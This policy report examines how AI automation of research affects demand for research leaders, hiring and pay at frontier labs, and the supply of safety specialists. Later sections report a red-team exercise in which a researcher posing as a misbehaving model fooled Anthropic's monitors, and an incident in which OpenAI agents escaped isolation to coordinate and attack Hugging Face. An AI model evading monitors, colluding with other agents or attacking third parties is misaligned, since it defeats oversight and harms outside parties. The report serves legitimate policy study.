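The link between expertise and success may also be partly circular. The classifier counted asking Claude to verify something as a sign of expertise, and Anthropic counted a passing test as a sign of success. A careful user would score higher on both without necessarily producing better work. A session that goes smoothly may also make its user look more expert than she is. The looser measure of success is less affected by the first problem because it doesn't require hard evidence. On that measure, novices at least partly succeeded 77% of the time and more experienced users 91% to 92%. Novices failed completely more than twice as often, so the advantage of expertise is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

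Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in finding that people in any profession can use it. The users also chose the product themselves, and a lawyer who installs a coding agent is probably more comfortable with computers than most lawyers. A government that gave agents to a whole ministry therefore shouldn't expect the same small gap between programmers and everyone else.

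The study is least informative about the elite research directors that older talent strategies tried to attract. A typical session had only about four exchanges with Claude, and few of the users were frontier researchers. Verified success also counts repairing a small script the same as finding a much better way to train a model. An outstanding researcher's main advantage may be choosing more valuable goals, which can't be detected by measuring whether people reached the goals they chose. The modest gap between intermediate users and experts is therefore good evidence about routine technical work but very weak evidence about research taste.

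Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, since that would mean models were starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. A government could test this with its own trainees by giving novices, competent users and experts the same agent and the same research tasks, and repeating the test with each new generation of models. Specialists who don't know who did the work could check it for hidden errors. If the novices caught up, the government could shorten or drop the training course.

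## Whom AI companies hire and what they pay research leaders

Hiring costs a company money, so it is stronger evidence of which people the company thinks it lacks than an employee's survey claim that AI has made her twelve times as productive. But companies also hire to sell their products, replace people who leave and keep talent away from rivals, so hiring data need careful interpretation.

### Staff numbers have grown alongside automation

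So far, automating coding hasn't made Anthropic or OpenAI smaller. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. In the third quarter of 2026, its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The eightfold rise in the previous quarter was for the typical engineer, whereas a few people running many agents can raise an average considerably. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees during 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*.

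Much of the hiring is for sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed job openings in March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

Those low research shares are weak evidence that researchers are easy to find, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and companies approach many researchers privately. Lindsay found seven research posts across OpenAI's ten named research teams and suggested private recruiting as one explanation (*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*).

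Counts of people are more useful. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results, which are in the first two columns of figures below. The last column covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and comes from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

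| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | People hired for each one who left | Recruits still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 | 78% |
| Meta | no figure | 3 | 64% |

A fast-growing company hires many people for each one who leaves, even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. The first two columns together imply that roughly 7% of staff leave Anthropic each year and 21% leave OpenAI. The two-year figures imply about 11% and 18%, so Anthropic probably does keep its people better than OpenAI. DeepMind's ratio is for the third quarter of 2026, while the others are for 2025. In 2023, DeepMind's ratio was about 12.

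Sixty percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Such moves matter a great deal to the companies but don't change how many of these people exist.

Much less evidence is available for China. Zeki found that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was gaining ground in Asia-Pacific, but Nolan gives no headcount for it.

### Junior posts, and a warning sign that may come late

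Junior hiring has fallen sharply across the wider technology industry. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) by SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, compares current hiring with 2019 at 12 large companies, including Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Entry-level hiring has fallen by about 65%, overall hiring by 25%, and engineering hiring by 11%.

Within engineering, the share of research engineers has grown by 28% since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the share of security staff by 3%. Juniors have therefore lost share to research staff, and probably a little to security staff. Engineering management posts are flat or declining as a share of hiring, so juniors haven't lost share to managers in the same way. Each engineering manager at the large companies now has about 12 engineers, up from 10.

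SignalFire gives no separate figure for infrastructure, but the frontier companies are recruiting for it. In March, OpenAI had 21 openings for its chip programme, and Anthropic was looking for people to oversee data centre design. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a small archive of job advertisements, lists the ten OpenAI posts that had been open longest as of August. Nearly all were in data, infrastructure, safety or security. Several had been open for more than two years, perhaps because OpenAI can't find the right people or because it just leaves the advertisements up.

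Toner and colleagues proposed that it would be a warning sign if companies laid off entry-level research engineers while hiring research scientists. That hasn't clearly happened. The share of research engineers has grown, even though their work should be automated first. The divide between beginners and experienced people is clearer than the one between engineers and scientists.

AI agents can't be the whole reason for that divide. Technology hiring crashed in early 2023, two years before Anthropic released Claude Code, after a boom that low interest rates had helped create. The crash left many experienced people competing for fewer jobs. SignalFire argues that AI has since taken over the routine tasks juniors used to learn from, and that juniors can slow a team down now that reviewing code is the bottleneck. Both claims are plausible, but hiring totals can't separate these effects from the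 effect of higher interest rates.

Workforce data may also lag behind changes in people's work. An engineer who used to write experiment code may now supervise agents that write it, while her title, salary and team stay the same, so the data would not show that her old job has gone. A company growing as fast as Anthropic can also find new work for people it no longer needs in their old roles, and it may prefer keeping them idle to letting a rival hire them.

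Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how much research computing goes to experiments designed mainly by AI. This indicator could change sooner, because a company can reassign chips in an afternoon without dismissing anyone. Some of the new posts may speed up that change, since Anthropic was recruiting people to build realistic environments where agents can train on long tasks.

### What a research leader decides

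OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, helps decide which ideas get computing power. He ranks about 300 projects in a laboratory of 500 people, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). That is fewer than two people per project on average, so much of the ranking must be about which projects get chips. Core Memory describes employees begging him for more chips.

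A leader also has to decide which results to trust. Suppose the team that trained a model on easy problems first now wants to use the method in the company's next main model. Its evidence is a week-long test on a few hundred chips. The leader must judge whether the gain will carry over to a far more expensive run, and which other project should lose its chips. If she refuses, nobody runs the project and she may never learn whether she was right, which makes leadership hard to learn and even harder to measure.

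Some decisions concern the whole research programme. Early in 2026, OpenAI expected to build its robotics work on its video generator, Sora, but its general models then proved able to control robots directly. The company moved its robotics researchers into Chen's core group and its robotics hardware staff into another division, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*. Cutting costs was part of the reason, but someone still had to recognise that better general models had made the original plan outdated.

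Executives sometimes recruit researchers personally. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire, and Chen was willing to do the same. According to SignalFire, 9.2% of staff at frontier companies work in recruiting and human resources, a higher share than at the big technology companies. Frontier companies evidently find it hard to hire and keep the people they want.

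### Why pay is a poor measure of skill

In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the start-up Character.AI and bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind today's language models. He reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion (NDTV, *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*), and left for OpenAI less than two years later.

Shazeer owned an estimated 30% to 40% of Character.AI, so much of the money was for his shares. The amount therefore doesn't show that almost nobody else could do his job.

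Anthropic's accounts are just as hard to interpret. The company spent over $322,000 per employee in one quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, but nearly two-thirds of that was stock. The value of an employee's stock depends heavily on when they joined. Options from 2023 and earlier let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents, and the company set a listing price of $83, so an assistant who joined early could end up richer than a senior scientist who joined last month.

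Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received $720,250 in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He also received 14 million options at $1.30 when he joined in 2024. Those would be worth about $1.1 billion at $83 a share, but neither that figure nor his 2025 pay is a good estimate of how well he does his job.

Bidding wars raise pay further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025, arguing that a person whom Zuckerberg happened to pick shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Amodei had an interest in keeping pay down, but his company still had the best retention in the table, so people weigh things other than pay.

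A recruit may also know a competitor's methods. According to Fortune (2025), DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers to protect its research, and AI companies have used strict noncompete agreements. Such knowledge can be very valuable to a rival but lose most of that value within a few months. A famous researcher can also bring other people. Two of John Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, followed him to Anthropic soon after he moved there in June 2026.

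Total spending is a little more informative than individual fortunes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and about $3.1 billion on staff. Staff accounted for roughly a quarter of that combined spending. This share still can't show whether judgement is becoming more valuable relative to execution, because much of the computing serves customers, many employees work in sales, and a rising share price makes staff look more expensive.

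### What Meta got for $14.3 billion

Meta's recent history is the closest thing to a test of what new leaders can do. Its Llama 4 model disappointed developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a training data supplier, for a stake of roughly half. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and brought his most senior engineers with him, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. The new group became Meta Superintelligence Labs.

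The group released its first model, Muse Spark, ten months later, on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Reviewers praised its visual understanding, but Wang acknowledged that it trailed its rivals in coding. Meta employees who tested it for software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude. In October, Meta released the Muse Wonder models, which it built to run agents (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*).

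Meta got back into the race after changing its leaders, but it is much less clear how much credit they deserve. Some insiders said Muse Spark used code and data from Llama 4, which would mean the old team contributed too, although Wang had described it as built from scratch. Meta also hired other prominent researchers. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, puts the cost of the whole effort at over $100 billion and reports the finance chief's warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms." Every frontier company's models improved over the same months, and nobody knows what Meta's previous leaders would have achieved with the same money.

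The team didn't stay together for long either. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), Tulloch, one of the team's researchers, left in September after delaying his departure until the Muse launch.

Shazeer's moves are no easier to interpret. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* says people credit him with a key role in helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT, but he had a co-lead, a large team and Google's computing power. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, reports that he will research methods of building models at OpenAI. If Google now falls behind, that won't prove he was essential, because people often leave when they can see that a company is falling behind.

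### Do agents make a good leader worth more?

The argument that automation makes good research leaders more valuable is mostly about scale. Suppose a leader chooses projects slightly better than the next candidate, so that each dollar spent on research computing yields 2% more. If the company spends $100 million a year on this computing, she is worth $2 million a year more than the other candidate. If AI agents let the company usefully spend $5 billion a year, the same 2% is worth $100 million a year.

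A very large salary can therefore reflect a very small difference in skill. By the same reasoning, a leader is worth much less to an organisation with few chips. Even if CAISI spent the whole $84 million budget that IFP proposes on computing, her 2% would be worth about $1.7 million. This is another reason to fund computing power alongside people.

Agents also add to Anthropic's existing surplus of projects. As long as computing power is scarce, ranking proposals becomes more important as they become easier to produce.

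The main objection to valuing research leadership so highly is that most progress may come from many small improvements that are easy to measure, where agents can make up for a lack of taste by trying more ideas. OpenAI's robotics plan suggests that leadership could also lose value if the next general model makes a carefully planned specialised programme unnecessary.

AI companies may pay research leaders highly now and still expect to need far fewer of them in a few years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which the company believes it must do to survive against its rivals.

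Leadership probably becomes more valuable, at least for a while, in the few decisions that commit a large share of a company's chips, but there is little reason to think the same of everyone with a senior research title. SignalFire finds that the best-paid senior engineers without management duties now earn as much as directors or more, so companies seem to be paying extra for technical judgement rather than for supervising people. A general management course would do little to teach that judgement.

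### Training and interviews for work with agents

Companies have begun to change how people learn the job, often without planning to. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic account of new data scientists giving Claude Code the whole codebase and having it explain how the parts fit together. In 2025, Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers and found that staff now took many questions to Claude before asking a colleague. One said junior people came to them less often.

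Staff mostly learn by trial and error what to hand over to AI. They start with tasks that are self-contained, easy to check and harmless if they go wrong, and delegate more as their trust grows. This works less well for people who can't yet recognise a bad answer. A security engineer said Claude proposed a very clever but dangerous solution, like something a talented junior might suggest. It took experience to see the problem. New employees may become productive sooner but get less of the mentoring that would help them check the AI's work.

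The investor SignalFire urges companies to replace graduate programmes with apprenticeships in which juniors run, test and improve AI workflows, and review difficult decisions with senior engineers. It names no company that has tried this.

It also recommends hiring graduates who can manage agents and audit their code, and advises applicants to show finished work. A traditional coding exercise wouldn't test those abilities. An employer could instead adapt a planted-error test by giving the candidate an agent and watching what she chooses to check.

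### Training leaders or attracting them

Many of today's research leaders learned the work over many years inside companies. Shazeer joined Google in 2000. David Silver spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind, where he led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and Jeff Dean spent 27 years at Google before leaving in August 2026. Wang is only 29 and had run a data company, so decades in a laboratory aren't the only route to the job. It is too early, though, to call him a success as a research leader.

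No degree can reproduce that experience, because students don't get to divide up thousands of chips. But a government could give promising mid-career researchers a real computing budget and make them choose among competing projects. It could also run a few of the projects they rejected to show them what they had missed, which company leaders rarely find out. The idea is untested and would probably produce competent leaders of public research programmes rather than rivals to Chen.

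Attracting experienced leaders is faster, but governments can't match stock in a company about to go public. They may have more to offer people who want freedom. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that frustration, low morale and rivals' money had driven departures, and some researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Zeki noted that DeepMind's recruiting weakened as it tightened its publication rules. A public laboratory could promise long projects and open publication, but a researcher used to Google's computing power would soon leave if the laboratory had very little.

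A country can keep a research leader who changes employers. When Silver left Google's DeepMind, he stayed in Britain and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London with $1.1 billion in initial funding. Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI was a serious loss for Google but made little difference to the supply of research leaders in the United States, because both companies are American.

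## What researchers expect to remain human work

Training new research leaders would take years, so a government needs some idea of which skills AI development will still require when they are ready. Hiring and pay mostly reflect current demand. AI researchers have offered many opinions about the future, but they disagree sharply and have said far more about some of the five skills than others.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the most detailed interviews. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research and what risks that would bring. They didn't ask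 which tasks AI would automate last, but many participants touched on this when they explained what might slow automation down.

### Directing and checking research

Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The fifteen included both sceptics and people who expected fast progress. Seventeen participants described AI mastering programming first and becoming capable of discovery later. The first part has held up well, since AI now writes most of the code at the frontier companies.

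A PhD student said research ideas might be harder to automate because most are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data, which doesn't help them recognise the exceptions.

Two participants called the bottleneck "validation". They reasoned that AI can easily generate ideas, but someone has to separate the good ones from the bad. This is mostly research taste rather than verification, so the interviews offer much less evidence about whether people will still be needed to find errors in finished work.

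One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. On this view, AI research is a huge search through the settings that affect a model's performance, and AI can keep getting better at searching. Researchers mainly disagree about whether a score can guide that search.

Some participants named evidence that would matter to them. One company researcher thought human time would stop limiting progress once models could evaluate and rank their own answers. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. The TASTE comparison of safety proposals comes fairly close to testing that ability, and all but one of the models scored near chance.

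### Research leadership

Strategy and leadership form the top rung of the CSET ladder, but company leaders expect AI to reach it quickly. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

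In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company announced on schedule that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

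OpenAI's meeting its intern-level target is a good reason to take its next target seriously, although the company wrote the definition and judged its own success. But interns get well-defined tasks from someone else, so evidence that AI can do several days of such work does little to show that it can decide how to divide a company's chips among 300 projects.

Leadership might also remain human because people refuse to hand it over to AI. OpenAI holds that further development should depend on keeping humans in control, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But one professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected competition to work against this. Once people become the bottleneck, the professor said, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

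Even if people keep making the final decisions, few people may be needed to make them. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a small number of people. A skill can therefore remain necessary while fewer jobs use it, which makes it a poor basis for a large training programme.

### Safety and alignment expertise

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This suggests they expect a growing need for safety work, but AI could end up doing most of it.

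Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, share the concern that people may get worse at finding problems as they do less of the research, and they consider reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so people inside AI companies share this worry. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same.

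The same paper accepts that AI could speed up safety research too, and agents have already outperformed researchers' ideas for fixing known faults. How much of this work AI can take over probably depends on how well researchers can measure safety. In their earlier paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because an AI system might hide its misbehaviour, leaving researchers unsure whether it had become safer. That would be another reason to value people who can devise trustworthy tests.

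### Engineering and clearances

AI researchers are a poor source of evidence on the other two skills, skilled trades and security clearances. Field and colleagues didn't ask them about these, so the lack of answers isn't evidence against either.

Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit on automated research. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a company can deploy better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Both points indirectly suggest that physical engineering will still matter after much of the coding is automated, but they don't show which engineers are scarce.

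Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. In seven interviews, researchers said governments might intervene, for example by requiring access for their agencies. A government that wanted such access would need cleared personnel who understood the technology.

### How soon the human tasks might run out

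The best-known simple forecast is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Kwa published in February. It assumes that people work only on tasks AI can't yet do, and that AI never holds them up:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, f is the share of tasks that AI has automated, C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as companies get more computing power and use it more efficiently. Kwa starts with 25% to 50% of tasks automated in January 2026. In the median simulation, the share passes 99% in 2032.

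In Kwa's model, the share of tasks that AI does never reaches 100%, and the whole staff moves to the remaining tasks, so the model doesn't imply that companies will need only one researcher in a hundred when AI does 99% of the tasks. Kwa assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that. With exponents from the middle of his ranges, doubling the staff immediately raises research output by about 16%, whether AI does half of the tasks or 99% of them. This result follows from his assumptions that AI can't substitute for people on the remaining tasks and that the staff can do them, though a coder whose work has disappeared might not be able to.

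The model also doesn't identify the last 1%. It counts early research taste as part of planning for coding and leaves out more advanced research taste. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and describes the parameters as basically educated guesses. He thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Other forecasts are faster or less certain. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, but acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult. Forecasting experts in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two at 18%, even in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

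Forecasts in this field also go out of date quickly. A METR employee who made predictions on 14 January 2026 about that year's progress in software engineering found them much too conservative a month later, and explained why in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*.

### How young mathematicians have responded

Mathematics gives an early look at how people entering a field react when AI starts solving its major problems. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, 69.9% said they were less likely to continue in academic mathematics than they had been a couple of months earlier, and about 9% said they were more likely to.

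The 70% figure counts everyone whose chance of staying fell, whether from 95% to 90% or from 50% to 5%, so it doesn't show how many plan to leave. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released over 700 more results, so the mood may have worsened since.

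The written answers are more useful for judging which skills might last. One respondent thought mathematics used to consist of solving problems and explaining the solutions, and that people would be left with the explaining. Another doubted that anyone would pay for explanation on a large scale. A third was spending more time formulating problems and seeing how results fit together, but expected AI to take over that work too within a year or so.

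Several professors had sent one respondent AI-generated proofs to check, and the respondent found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker". This is a problem for any plan to train large numbers of people to verify AI research. Even if the work is necessary, it may drive away the people who would be best at it, particularly if they entered the field because they enjoy solving problems. A government may have to offer checkers some research of their own.

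Senior mathematicians have been more confident that understanding will remain human work. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with over 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, at their main international congress in July 2026. Many expected AI to keep complementing human talent, at least for a while. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at the work professional mathematicians do now. He was joining OpenAI's safety team and trying to direct others into AI safety, and at least one survey respondent was considering the same move.

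These reactions may not carry over to AI research. A computer can check a formal proof, which gives AI a fast and reliable signal to learn from and leaves less for people to check. Computers can't settle most claims about training methods that way, so people could remain necessary for longer in AI research.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. AI research has many clear measures of success, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and a strong commercial motive to automate it. A company can also profit from a better model that nobody understands, whereas mathematicians care about understanding for its own sake. If people still explain results in AI research, it will probably be because somebody needs to oversee the systems.

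### Why more evidence may not settle it

At the CSET workshop in July 2025, some of the participants with strong views expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people at everything. The others expected progress to be slower and to level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

Toner and colleagues give an example of the two camps interpreting the same fact differently. Models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. To the slow camp, this looked like a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast camp could blame poor software tools and expect models to improve quickly once someone built better ones.

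Researchers who expect slow automation argue that rising test scores are a poor guide to how much real work AI can do. Many real tasks are "messy", with vague goals, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with and no clear measure of success, and tests include few such tasks. If these researchers are right, people will keep the messy work, and choosing problems and running a research programme are much messier than routine coding.

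In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Counting the experts on each side won't help much to settle the disagreement, because where they work may influence their views. The company researchers had closer experience of recent progress, but their employers have to impress investors, and people who believe in fast progress are more likely to take those jobs. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said they might lose funding for talking about such scenarios.

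The sample is also biased, because only about one in seven of the invited researchers took part, and Field and colleagues found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but not of how common each view is. Outsiders can't easily check those reasons, because the most informative data belong to AI companies, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

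### Choosing skills without choosing a forecast

A government can start spending before it decides which camp is right. One of IFP's tests for policies on automated research is that they should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if full automation never arrives. The same test works for skills, as long as the government also asks whether they would be useful if automation came early.

A one-year course that taught working scientists to design fair comparisons and find errors in AI experiments would do well on both counts, because its first graduates could be at work before March 2028 and would remain useful if progress then stalled. Safety expertise also does well because it is valuable in all four CSET scenarios. A new four-year degree in running routine experiments would be worthwhile only if automation soon slowed down a lot.

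A government should write down in advance what would make it change its plans, because each camp can explain away awkward results afterwards. For example, it could fund a course for two years and agree to redesign it if AI systems matched experienced researchers at judging proposals in a field outside the systems' training data.

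## The supply of safety and alignment specialists

Only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, but fellowships may train twice that many newcomers in 2026. A government should find out which kind of specialist is missing before it pays for more training places.

### What the specialists do

Alignment researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended. MATS Research, which runs one of the field's best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that frontier AI companies divide safety work between researchers, who try out new ideas, and engineers, who build the successful ones into products. An engineer might have to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often without making it worse at coding. Companies fill these engineering jobs mostly from their own staff, who already know the systems.

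Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could help someone carry out, for example, a cyberattack or a biological attack. According to IFP, they have to experiment with the tools and instructions they give the model, because a poor set-up can hide its abilities. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the question was flawed.

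Monitoring specialists build systems that watch AI agents for misbehaviour, then try to defeat those systems themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Companies can read their models' reasoning, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

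When something goes wrong, incident investigators work out what an AI system did and why. Auditors check whether a company's safety work is as good as the company claims. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposed scale with four levels of audit. From the second level up, auditors spend months examining a company's systems and interviewing staff about how its procedures work in practice.

### Counting a small field

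*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 1,100 people work in AI safety, based on adding up the staff of individual organisations. About 600 did technical work, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 did other work, up from 100. The figures for companies rely partly on published research, so they may leave out people whose work stays internal. The number of technical staff doubled in three years, while Anthropic's total workforce grew more than fivefold in less than two years.

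Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of safety staff at the leading companies. Mentat's summary of that column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count has no clear definition of a safety job, so it might or might not include a researcher who spends half her week making a model more honest.

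Both counts put the number of technical specialists in the hundreds, so a government that hired a hundred of them would take a noticeable share. Neither count is precise enough to track small changes from year to year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has already hired that many. It has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 accounts of DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. If the staff ratio also holds for technical people, CAISI has about 30 of them. (The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

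| | Yearly funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | about $15 million, a third of it from a loan | perhaps 30 technical |
| White House request for CAISI in 2027 | $27 million | no figure |
| IFP's plan for CAISI | at least $84 million | 184 in total |
| AISI | roughly $60 million to $90 million | over 100 technical |

The range for AISI depends on whether Transformer's comparison includes CAISI's loan. Congress may also change CAISI's funding. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

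IFP's $84 million is mostly for people. It assumes a salary of $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the full cost of employing someone. It then adds 10% for overheads, and on top of that 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. For 184 people, this gives:

184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.1 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million

Computing gets about $5.7 million of the $84 million. One of OpenAI's heavier users of agents would use about that much computing in a year at list prices, so the budget looks far too small for a centre that has to test the most capable models. IFP itself now describes the $84 million as a minimum.

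### New work for auditors and investigators

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors have to check.

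Those standards will largely determine what kind of auditor is scarce. If companies only have to show that they have sensible procedures, an ordinary audit firm could probably do most of the auditing. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates for their AI management processes under an international standard. A months-long technical audit would be much harder to staff. If each of the six companies needed ten specialists, the audits would occupy 60 people, a tenth of the technical field in 2025. Many of the other specialists in the field already work for the companies and couldn't audit them independently.

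Incidents also create work for safety specialists. In the largest so far, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research investigated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings.

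The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. To read every transcript on site, each person would have had to read about 70 a day. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. IFP's whole computing budget for CAISI would pay for about 14 such investigations, with nothing left for routine testing.

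METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Most were probably much simpler than the Hugging Face attack. Even if each incident took three investigators six days on site, all 44 would take 792 working days, a little over three years of one person's time. Writing up the findings would add to that, and companies may find many more incidents as they use more agents. Even so, a country probably needs a few dozen rather than hundreds of good investigators who can start work within days.

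### Many beginners, few supervisors

Most newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which often last about three months and pair them with an experienced researcher. According to an April 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. Some may attend more than one programme, so the number of new specialists is probably lower. Policy fellowships train perhaps a few hundred more. Many of the technical programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

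MATS reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. It is too early for comparable figures on the 2026 intake, but they will probably be lower, because MATS is unusually prestigious and its earlier fellows had fewer competitors for each job.

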